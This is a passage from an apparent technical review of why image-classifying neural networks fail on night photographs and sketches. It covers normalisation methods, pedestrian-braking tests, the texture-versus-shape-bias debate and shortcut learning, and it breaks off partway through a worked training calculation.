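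Lidfeldt and colleagues also trained a second network to repaint night frames in the style of daytime ones. The classifier then got every empty scene right again, and 75% of the cyclists, but only 65% of the pedestrians. The repainting may have removed some of the people from the images.

### Dividing out the light

A network can compensate for uniform dimming by dividing differences in brightness by the average brightness. If dark fur has a brightness of 0.1 and the grass beside it 0.9, the difference is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, so the ratio is 1.6. At a tenth of the light, the difference is 0.08 and the average is 0.05, so the ratio is still 1.6.

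Lengyel and colleagues built a first layer on this principle. It uses the red, green and blue values at each point to estimate the total intensity E and two quantities that describe colour. It measures how fast each of the three changes from left to right and from top to bottom, and divides by E. It then squares the six results, adds them up, takes the logarithm, and rescales it using that image's own mean and standard deviation. The rest of the network receives the resulting map of edges instead of the colour picture. The layer also applies smoothing before the division to limit noise. Wider smoothing removes more noise but blurs more detail, so the width is set by training.

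The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CODaN, trained on daytime images only.

| Version of the network | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without random colour changes in training | 79.0% | 36.0% |
| Standard, with random colour changes in training | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| Edge map without the division by intensity | 79.8% | 50.0% |
| Batch statistics recomputed on the test images | 79.7% | 55.6% |
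| Edge map divided by intensity | 81.5% | 59.7% |

The random colour changes used to train the network that scored 48.3% alter the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of images. That network had therefore trained on artificially darkened pictures and still lost 32 points. Artificial darkening is evidently useful, but it is a poor substitute for real night images.

The most informative comparison is between the two edge maps, which differ only in the division. The division adds almost ten points at night and little by day, which is good evidence that light intensity causes some of the errors on real photographs. Recomputing the batch statistics closes about seven points of the gap, in line with the worked example, although the test batches may have been more evenly mixed than the images from a camera in use.

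Cancelling more of the lighting did not help further. Lengyel and colleagues tried three other edge maps that also ignore shadows and shading, one of which ignores the lamp's colour too. The three scored between 50.5% and 53.4% at night. Ignoring a quantity also removes it as a cue. These maps miss edges between areas with little colour, and they seem to amplify noise in dark regions.

Even the best version remained 22 points worse at night than by day. The theory behind it assumes matte surfaces and a single, even source of light, and a street with several lamps and wet tarmac has neither. The remaining errors could come from noise, glare, lost detail or the different selection of night pictures, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

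Lengyel and colleagues also rescaled each colour image by its own mean and standard deviation and fed it to the standard network, with no edge detection. This cancels uniform dimming exactly, yet accuracy at night was only about 42%. They conclude that a simple correction for intensity isn't enough to handle the shift. However, the rescaling also lowered daytime accuracy to 63%, which weakens their argument because it suggests that the rescaling did some separate damage.

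### Street scenes and a mechanism from biology

A car's software needs more than the name of one object. In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, pedestrian or sky. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues trained a convolutional segmentation network on daytime scenes from German cities. It scored 0.75 on new scenes of the same kind and 0.24 on 50 night scenes from Swiss cities. The change of country probably matters little, but the night scenes have coarser hand-drawn labels, according to Lengyel and colleagues, and coarser labels could lower even a good network's score.

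Moderate darkness did not hurt the network's performance. It scored 0.76 on the darkest fifth of the daytime test scenes, slightly above its average. Its training data included gloomy streets and deep shade, and a network can learn constants that work across the range of brightness it was trained on.

In another experiment, they altered daytime images and measured how far the network's predictions for the altered and original images overlapped. The overlap was 0.74 when they reduced average brightness to 60% of the original, but it fell as low as 0.37 for one hue when they simulated coloured light. So a change in lamp colour can disrupt the network's output more than a 40% loss of light, as the single-factor argument would suggest.

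The main purpose of the study was to test divisive normalisation, a calculation that neuroscientists use to describe how neurons adapt to their surroundings. Each response is divided by a constant plus a weighted sum of the responses near it:

yₖ = zₖ / (βₖ + Σ γₖₛ |zₛ|).

If z is 0.8, β is 0.1 and the weighted sum is 0.9, the output is 0.8/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.8. At a quarter of the light, z is 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.225, and the output is 0.2/0.325 = 0.62. The light has dropped by 75%, but the response has dropped by only 23%. Batch normalisation with stored averages divides by the same number everywhere in every image. In this calculation the divisor depends on the activity around each point, so a lamplit pavement and the dark doorway beside it are divided by different numbers.

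Four layers of this type raised the night score from 0.24 to 0.29 and the day score from 0.75 to 0.77. Under the most harmful coloured light, the overlap between predictions rose from 0.37 to 0.75. The layers made the network's output more stable, but they recovered only a tenth of the score it had lost between day and night. They also copy only one calculation from biological vision, whereas human eyes also have pupils that widen in the dark and rod cells that work in very weak light.

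Lengyel and colleagues tested their edge layer on the same 50 night scenes, using a different segmentation network trained on the same German streets. The layer raised the score from 0.34 to 0.42, while recomputing batch statistics gave 0.36. The best of the other methods they list reached 0.49, but it used night images in training.

### Night images in the training set

If the errors come from a lack of experience with night, then adding night images to the training set should remove them. One test used BDD100K, a collection of road images in which about half of the training images are from outside daytime hours. A network was trained on nearly 65,000 of these images to detect whether each of nine categories, such as car, bicycle and traffic light, was present. It did no worse outside daytime hours, averaging 89.7% on those images and 87.1% on a mixture of day and night.

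However, the task was easy. Recognizing from two red tail lights that a picture contains a car is easier than drawing an accurate outline around it, and other researchers have found that networks do worse at night when they have to outline or locate objects. The average also covers nine yes-or-no questions, and the answer to most of them is "no" for a typical image. Guessing "no" may be right even more often at night, when streets are empty. So the result shows that a network trained on enough night images can answer coarse questions after dark, but it doesn't show that night images are as easy to classify as daytime ones.

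Training on night images doesn't seem to solve the problem completely. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Neumann and colleagues in which leading pedestrian detectors remained less accurate at night even after such training. More training can't restore the information that the darkest images lack.

Zhang and colleagues compared the effect of darkness with the effect of rarity. They sorted videos of everyday activities by average brightness and tested a convolutional network and a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image directly. Only 1.9% of the videos in one collection and 8.3% in another were dark, with a brightness below 40. Both networks did far worse on these, and the drop was larger for the collection with fewer dark examples. But very bright videos were also rare in the training data, and both networks classified those without trouble.

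Their internal responses showed the same asymmetry. Average responses were similar for normal and very bright videos, but some channels changed dramatically once the brightness fell below 40. So rarity can't be the only cause. An unfamiliar image hurts performance more if it also lacks detail or alters the features the network relies on. The transformer failed in much the same way, so the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks.

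When Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added artificially fogged copies of the German street scenes to the training set, the score on night scenes rose from 0.24 to 0.34, twice the gain from divisive normalisation. This complicates the question of which experience the network needs, because fog makes a scene brighter and flatter, nearly the reverse of a lamplit night. Perhaps the fog stopped the network from relying on fine detail or on one level of brightness, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

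### Pedestrian braking in the dark

Many cars now brake automatically if their sensors detect a person in the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has compared crash rates for cars with and without this equipment. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that the systems reduced the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

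Unlit roads are often faster as well as darker, and the same study found no benefit on roads with limits of 50 miles per hour or more. The breakdown by lighting also rested on only about 650 crashes. But the IIHS also ran tests on a covered track, where it could repeat its daytime manoeuvres in full darkness. Seven of the eight vehicles had a camera, with or without radar, and these generally performed worse in the dark, particularly on low beams. The eighth, which had only radar, did equally well in both conditions but was the worst of all in daylight.

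Later car models have become better at braking for pedestrians at night. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating when the institute introduced a formal night test in August 2022. AAA, an American motoring association, found that systems avoided a test dummy at night in none of its trials in 2019 and in 60% in 2025, according to WTOP's *Technology in newer cars is making it a lot safer on the roads* (2025). The 60% figure comes from four vehicles tested at 25 miles per hour. To win the IIHS's highest award, a car now needs a good result in a pedestrian evaluation that covers both day and night, according to FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards*.

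The remaining failures can be strange. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests of three 2023 cars driven towards an adult dummy in the dark. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit it in 84% and 88% of runs, respectively, and neither slowed when it wore reflective strips on its limbs, whatever the street lighting. When the dummy wore white, the Honda didn't slow on an unlit road, slowed by 95% under weak street lighting, and slowed by only 62% when the lighting was twice as strong.

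Those strips make it easier for human drivers to recognise a moving person. A camera records them as a few bright shapes with little visible body between them. That is an unusual image of a pedestrian, and a network trained mostly on ordinary clothing could well misclassify it. But the IIHS says the cause is not clear. The tests measured how much each car slowed, which depends on the headlights, cameras, any radar and the braking rule as well as the classifier. The results don't show what kind of network each maker used, how many night scenes were in its training data, or whether a car failed to detect the dummy or detected it and still didn't brake.

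## Texture, local shape and global shape: which cues the networks use

A pencil sketch leaves out an animal's fur, and noise in a dark photograph can hide it. If networks identify animals mainly by the texture of their fur, the two failures have a common cause. This has been the best-known explanation since 2018, but later experiments have challenged the evidence for it and the way researchers measure reliance on texture.

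A texture is a surface pattern, such as fur or brick, whose statistics are the same across a region. Local shape is the contours within a small patch, and global shape is the arrangement of contours over the whole object. A network that identifies a flamingo by the curve of its beak uses local shape. To use global shape, it would have to relate the beak to the neck and legs.

### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

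To separate the effect of missing texture from that of an unfamiliar style, Geirhos and colleagues made images whose cues conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A program runs the picture of elephant skin through a convolutional network and calculates, for each pair of filters i and j, the sum

G(i, j) = Σₘ F(i, m) · F(j, m),

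where F(i, m) is the response of filter i at position m. If one filter gives 2, 0 and 1 at three positions and another gives 1, 0 and 3, the sum is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. It stays at 5 if the positions trade places, so these sums record which features occur together and discard where they occur. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its sums resemble those of the elephant skin, while its responses at each position stay close to those of the cat photograph.

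Geirhos and colleagues combined their object photographs with 48 texture pictures in this way to make 1,280 images. They told volunteers there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For one image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

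The measure excludes answers that match neither cue, which are common. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50 on this type of image. It gave the shape class 11.7% of the time and the texture class 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither.

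### Recognition from small patches

Texture could dominate only if it were enough to classify most photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested something close to this with networks they called BagNets. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which limits the receptive field at the top of the network to a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet scores every such square for all thousand classes and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result, and a picture of five loose wheels would score higher as a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

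A BagNet using squares 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the picture's area, had the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With squares 17 pixels wide it scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Most ImageNet photographs can therefore be classified without global shape. The scores don't show that texture alone is enough, because the squares also contain local shapes and parts of other objects. The BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks, and they identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

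It also doesn't follow that ordinary networks work this way, though Brendel and Bethge offer some evidence that VGG-16 nearly does. They used the sums G to turn photographs into seamless jumbles of their own features. People find many of these jumbles very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In deeper networks such as ResNet-50, distant parts of an image affected each other's contribution more, which suggests that these networks use somewhat larger structures.

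### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the same architecture would learn shape if texture didn't help it predict the class. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A dog in these images keeps its contours, but its surface has brush strokes unrelated to its class.

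The table gives top-five accuracy for ResNet-50 and for three BagNets.

| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on repainted ones | Trained and tested on repainted photographs | Trained on repainted photographs, tested on ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
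| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The smallest BagNet's accuracy drops from 70% on photographs to 10% on repainted ones, even when it is trained on repainted photographs, so repainting removes most of the information in tiny patches. ResNet-50 still reaches 79% after the same training, so it must use larger structures. The training also raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%, which shows that a convolutional network can learn to strongly prefer shape.

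Features learned from repainted images work fairly well on photographs, although features learned from photographs are nearly useless on repainted images. According to the texture account, this is because both sets contain contours while only the photographs contain informative texture. But the repainted images also vary far more in appearance, and that variety alone might produce features that transfer well.

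The network trained only on repainted images ranked the correct class first for 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% after normal training, so texture is a useful cue where it is available. Training on repainted images made the network more accurate on images with added noise or altered contrast but less accurate on blurred ones, and all three distortions occur in night photographs.

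### The challenge to the texture account

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict experiment on three grounds. First, the texture pictures contain colour and pieces of contour as well as texture; the one for "bottle" may show many bottles side by side. Second, style transfer covers the background with the texture. ResNet-50 averages its features over 49 cells, so if the texture fills all 49 and the object's outline crosses only 16, equally strong responses in each cell give the texture an average about three times as high. Third, the icons on the answer screen were silhouettes, which may have led people towards shape. This could inflate the human score but doesn't affect the networks.

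Two studies from 2026 support the complaint about the texture pictures. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" or "woven", and used a program to group them by the sums G. The best grouping captured about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information in the human categories. Style transfer evidently copies something that only partly matches texture as people perceive it.

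Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who can't identify the texture will answer with the shape, regardless of which cue they would prefer if both were clear, so 95.9% probably overstates the human preference for shape.

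Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They disrupted global shape by cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Their 800 photographs covered the 16 familiar categories, and a ResNet-50 had classified most of them with high confidence. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and either picked a name from an alphabetical list or pressed a "not clear" button.

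The table shows how much accuracy each kind of viewer kept, relative to its accuracy on intact photographs. CLIP is a transformer trained on images with captions.

| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
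| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. They also conclude that convolutional networks don't inherently rely on it, because the same architecture kept 62% after modern training. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% despite modern training, so such training does not always help.

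### Are shuffled photographs a fair test?

The comparison between 28% and 80% is not fully direct, because the two treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues could therefore still lose more from the shuffle. The shape index also seems unreliable, because it compares edges at matching positions. When a piece moves, the contour inside it counts as lost even though it is intact.

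The pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse shuffle and 37 in the fine one. ResNet-50 did well with the larger pieces and badly with the smaller ones, which suggests that it needs structures of intermediate size. These could be as large as a whole head or wheel, so "local" describes them only loosely.

Shuffled photographs are also unfamiliar images. A 6 × 6 grid makes ten straight cuts across the picture, and each can act as a sharp edge of a kind photographs seldom contain. A 33-pixel square fits inside a 37-pixel piece in only 25 of 1,369 positions, or less than 2%. Nearly every square that a BagNet uses would therefore contain a cut, so the network's accuracy could fall even though it never uses the arrangement of the pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling may introduce such artefacts. They add that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, for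 example by masking out squares, so part of the improvement from 28% to 62% may come from familiarity with such alterations.

A similar experiment gave nearly the opposite result. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same picture. The cells average about 40 pixels across, close to the size of Burgert's smaller pieces. To remove texture, they used a much longer smoothing process, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, correctly classified 98.9% of the original pictures, 84.8% of the scrambled ones and 32.6% of the smoothed ones.

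The heavier smoothing probably explains much of the difference on texture, though it must also erase small contours. It can't explain why ResNet-101 did so well on the scrambled pictures. The two studies used different networks, photographs and scoring rules, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. Both the texture account and the local-shape account have support from an experiment in which removing the proposed cue hurt performance most.

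The experiments consistently show that older convolutional networks make little use of how an object's parts are arranged. VGG-16 did well on jumbled features, and ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when nine large pieces of a photograph were rearranged. But people kept 97% of theirs in the same test. A single large piece often shows enough to name the object, so the test is weak evidence about whether people and networks differ in their ability to use global shape when they need it.

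### Why a sketch with intact contours still fails

If the networks rely on texture, they fail on sketches simply because a sketch of an animal leaves out the fur. The failure is harder to explain if they rely on local shape, since a careful line drawing keeps the contours of the eye, ear and paw.

The network may have learned local shape only as it appears in photographs, as steps in brightness rather than pen lines. Baker and colleagues' results support this, because VGG-19 did much better on filled silhouettes than on their outlines, although neither had any natural texture. The networks' success with coloured-in drawings is also hard to explain if they use only texture, since these drawings contain flat colour and shading but little realistic texture such as fur or wood grain.

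In many freehand sketches, parts can be identified only from their surroundings, as when a circle stands for an eye. A network that recognised parts without relating them would fail on these sketches even if it could cope with pen lines. This may be why VGG-16 still misclassified most loose sketches after retraining on detailed drawings.

The accounts are compatible if the network has learned several cues and gives them unequal weight. Hermann and colleagues found that the later layers of ImageNet-trained networks contain more information about shape than the networks' answers reflect. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) froze all the convolutional filters of a network trained on photographs and used repainted images to retrain only the γ and β of the normalisation layers, which rescale and shift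 each channel. The network's shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130. The filters must already have responded to shape, and adjusting the channels was enough to give those responses more weight.

### Crops, colour changes and the preference for texture

Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks prefer texture because their design makes shape harder to learn. They used Navon figures, which are large letters made of many small copies of another letter. A large H made of small Ss has H as its shape and S as its texture, so naming the shape and naming the texture use the same 26 letters. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples for the large letter.

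The networks' preference for texture comes partly from random cropping, a routine step in training. Programs usually cut a random rectangle from each photograph and enlarge it to full size, so that the network rarely receives the same image twice. The rectangle may cover as little as 8% of the photograph, and might show part of an animal's flank but none of its outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, which helps to explain why random crops are standard.

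They also applied colour distortion, blur and noise to the training photographs. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50 as they added one change after another. The last two columns count only the network's first choice.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
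| Blur and noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Stronger changes and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape bias and accuracy on sketches both rose, as the texture account predicts, but at different stages. Colour distortion accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches while barely changing the shape bias. The later changes raised the shape bias from 25.8% to 62.2% but accuracy on sketches by only 2.4 points, so they affected which cue the network uses much more than how well it recognises drawn shapes. The resulting network mostly classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict, and yet it still misclassifies about 70% of sketches.

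### Coarse and fine detail

A different account describes cues by their scale. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image, so broad patches of light and shade have low frequencies and fine hairs have high ones. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which spatial frequencies viewers depend on to recognise images. They converted ImageNet photographs to grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise confined to one of seven octave-wide frequency bands. For each band, they found the strength of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise is enough, recognition depends heavily on that band. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven results to find the width of the viewer's channel, the range of frequencies in which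 noise impairs recognition.

The channel of 14 people was 1.0 octave wide, while the channels of 76 networks, including transformers, were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide. A one-octave channel centred on 28 cycles per image would run from about 20 to 40 cycles, and a four-octave channel with the same centre would run from 7 to 112. Noise at 80 cycles would therefore disturb a network with the four-octave channel but not a person.

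This fits noisy night photographs well, because sensor noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel contains every frequency, and a wide channel lets more of it through. It explains less about clean sketches, which have no such noise. Subramanian and colleagues tested neither kind of image, but they found that networks with narrower channels tend to have a higher shape bias. Channel width accounts for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together account for 51%.

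That correlation doesn't establish that a wide channel causes a preference for texture, since the 76 networks also differ in architecture and training data. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, doesn't fit the pattern. It widened the channel further, but earlier studies had found that it raises shape bias.

### Shape bias as a predictor of robustness

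Geirhos and colleagues suggested that a stronger shape bias made their network more robust to distorted images. Mummadi and colleagues tested this by raising shape bias with methods that differed in how much they changed the variety of the training images. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, and gave all but the first version a second round of training that included ordinary photographs. They tested each version on 100 cue-conflict images and on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost. All the versions classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly.

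| First round of training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted photographs. The most robust version gave fewer shape answers than any other except the one trained only on photographs. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting works because it varies the appearance of images that still resemble photographs, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. This is strong evidence that shape bias in itself does not protect against noise and blur, but weaker evidence about sketches, which the study did not include among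 the corruptions.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, used a wider range of tests, including sketches and other renditions. They compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, to rule out effects of architecture. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Neither shape bias nor the frequency channel predicted accuracy across all types of test, and adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest. Many correlations reported in earlier studies disappeared once the architecture was fixed.

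Measuring shape bias as a ratio may be part of the problem. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures correctly has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network gets worse at identifying textures. When the researchers stored ResNet weights with fewer and fewer bits, accuracy on photographs fell while the measured shape bias rose.

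An alternative is to measure how well a network classifies images using each cue alone. Heinert and colleagues averaged a network's accuracy on their smoothed and scrambled pictures and divided by its accuracy on the originals. This gives (32.6 + 84.8)/(2 × 98.9) = 0.59 for ResNet-101 and 0.91 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Across 43 models, this number predicted robustness to corruption better than shape bias did. A network that can use either cue when the other is missing seems to handle corrupted images better than one with a strong shape bias.

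### Measuring and changing the preference in 2026

Kim and colleagues also built REFINED-BIAS to replace the cue-conflict test. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each image shows only one cue. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers, so an image counts for 0.5 if the correct class ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth.

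On this test, texture made up 0.49 of the combined score of a standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The two figures measure different things, however. The 0.49 comes from comparing how well the network recognises hourglasses by shape with how well it recognises coral by texture, and Kim and colleagues chose the classes to make each cue easy to recognise. A network could score equally on both and still follow texture whenever shape and texture conflict. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use shape when shape is clear, which agrees with the earlier evidence from its internal features.

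Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried to make networks rely more on shape by changing their architecture. Dilation puts gaps between the weights of a filter, so a 3 × 3 filter with a dilation of 3 covers 7 × 7 pixels with the same nine weights. The researchers took a network with dilated filters that Iwata and Okuda had trained on ImageNet for an earlier study, and trained only its last layer on each of several small image collections. It scored 57.6% on sketches in 100 classes, compared with 54.5% for a standard network given the same treatment. On photographs of dog breeds it scored 45.0%, compared with 71.5% for the standard network.

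Sawada and colleagues also tried a simpler change, dilating only the pooling and leaving the trained filters as they were. This lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on sketches and 12.8 on dogs. They infer a shift towards shape from accuracies like these, so the experiment is better evidence of how larger filters reduce accuracy than of shape bias. The drop on dogs makes sense because many breeds have similar outlines, and a network that loses fine detail loses much of what distinguishes their coats.

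## Why training favours cues that do not carry over

A standard ResNet-50 can classify by shape when shape is the only clear cue, yet it misclassifies most sketches. Training on photographs has led it to weigh cues in a way that suits photographs. This weighting comes partly from the training images and partly from how a network learns from them.

### Many rules fit the same images

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

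At least three rules fit those training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The loss is low for all three, so it does not distinguish the rule the designers intended from the other two. The network in this experiment had no convolutions. A convolutional design would have prevented it from using position, but not from counting white pixels.

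In this account, a shortcut is a rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same distribution, but fails on other images where the intended rule still works. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails even on new ones from the same distribution, so a held-out test set reveals overfitting but not shortcuts.

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what someone intended the network to learn, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition. Texture can be a borderline case. Fur is a real property of dogs, so a network can reasonably use it on photographs. Fur becomes a shortcut when the network depends on it so heavily that it can't use shape to recognise a dog in a drawing. The lawn behind the dog is more clearly a shortcut, because it isn't part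 of the dog.

### Animals recognised by their surroundings

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of a cow at the seaside, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal".

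"Recognition in Terra Incognita" tests how well a classifier trained on pictures from some places works in others. It uses 57,868 pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, at 20 places in the American Southwest. The pictures cover 15 classes of animal, such as bobcats, coyotes and birds. After further training on pictures from ten of the places, Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, misclassified 19.1% of pictures taken at those places on other days and 41.0% of pictures from nine new places in the same region.

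The background is a likely cause, since a fixed camera always records the same bushes and rocks, and each place has its own mix of species. But even when Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error rate more than doubled, from 8.1% at places the network had trained on to 19.6% at new ones. The boxes keep a little of the background, and the places also differ in their cameras, some of which use infrared light at night and others a white flash. The network's competence clearly depended on the places it had trained on, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of that was due to the background.

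Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Across nine broad classes, including dog, bird and vehicle, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 82.3% of the composites correctly when the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the six-point difference measures the effect of a misleading background.

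The same network classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, so cutting and pasting lowered its accuracy by about 14 points even with a suitable background, more than twice the effect of a misleading background. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine broad classes depended on the background more, with a difference of 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that either ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of images explained why the ImageNet-trained network depended on the background less.

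Backgrounds are informative. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, classified 40 to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that about 35% of their test images need the background for a correct answer, though this figure may include images the network misclassified because the object had been pasted onto another background. A network they trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on such composites than one trained on the original photographs, but it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful cue.

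A missing background seems to do less harm than a wrong one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested a ResNet-50 on the same nine classes, and it classified 92% of objects correctly on plain black backgrounds and 86% on random ones. Retraining its last layer on objects with random backgrounds made the network depend less on the background but improved its accuracy on renditions only slightly, so the blank paper around a sketched dog is probably a minor part of the problem.

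### Two cues and one training step

A small calculation shows how training can give the less reliable of two cues more influence. Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for an envelope. Each image has a texture cue, which is +2 or −2, and a shape cue, which is +1 or −1. In photographs, the sign of the texture cue matches that of the label 95% of the time, and the sign of the shape cue does so 99% of the time. The texture cue is larger because fur covers the whole animal, so it contributes more than an outline to the averages the network computes near its output.

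The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. It answers "dog" if s is positive. The loss for one image is

log(1 + exp(−ys)),

which is the softmax loss for the case of two classes. Each training step changes the weight of a cue x by the step size times the average of

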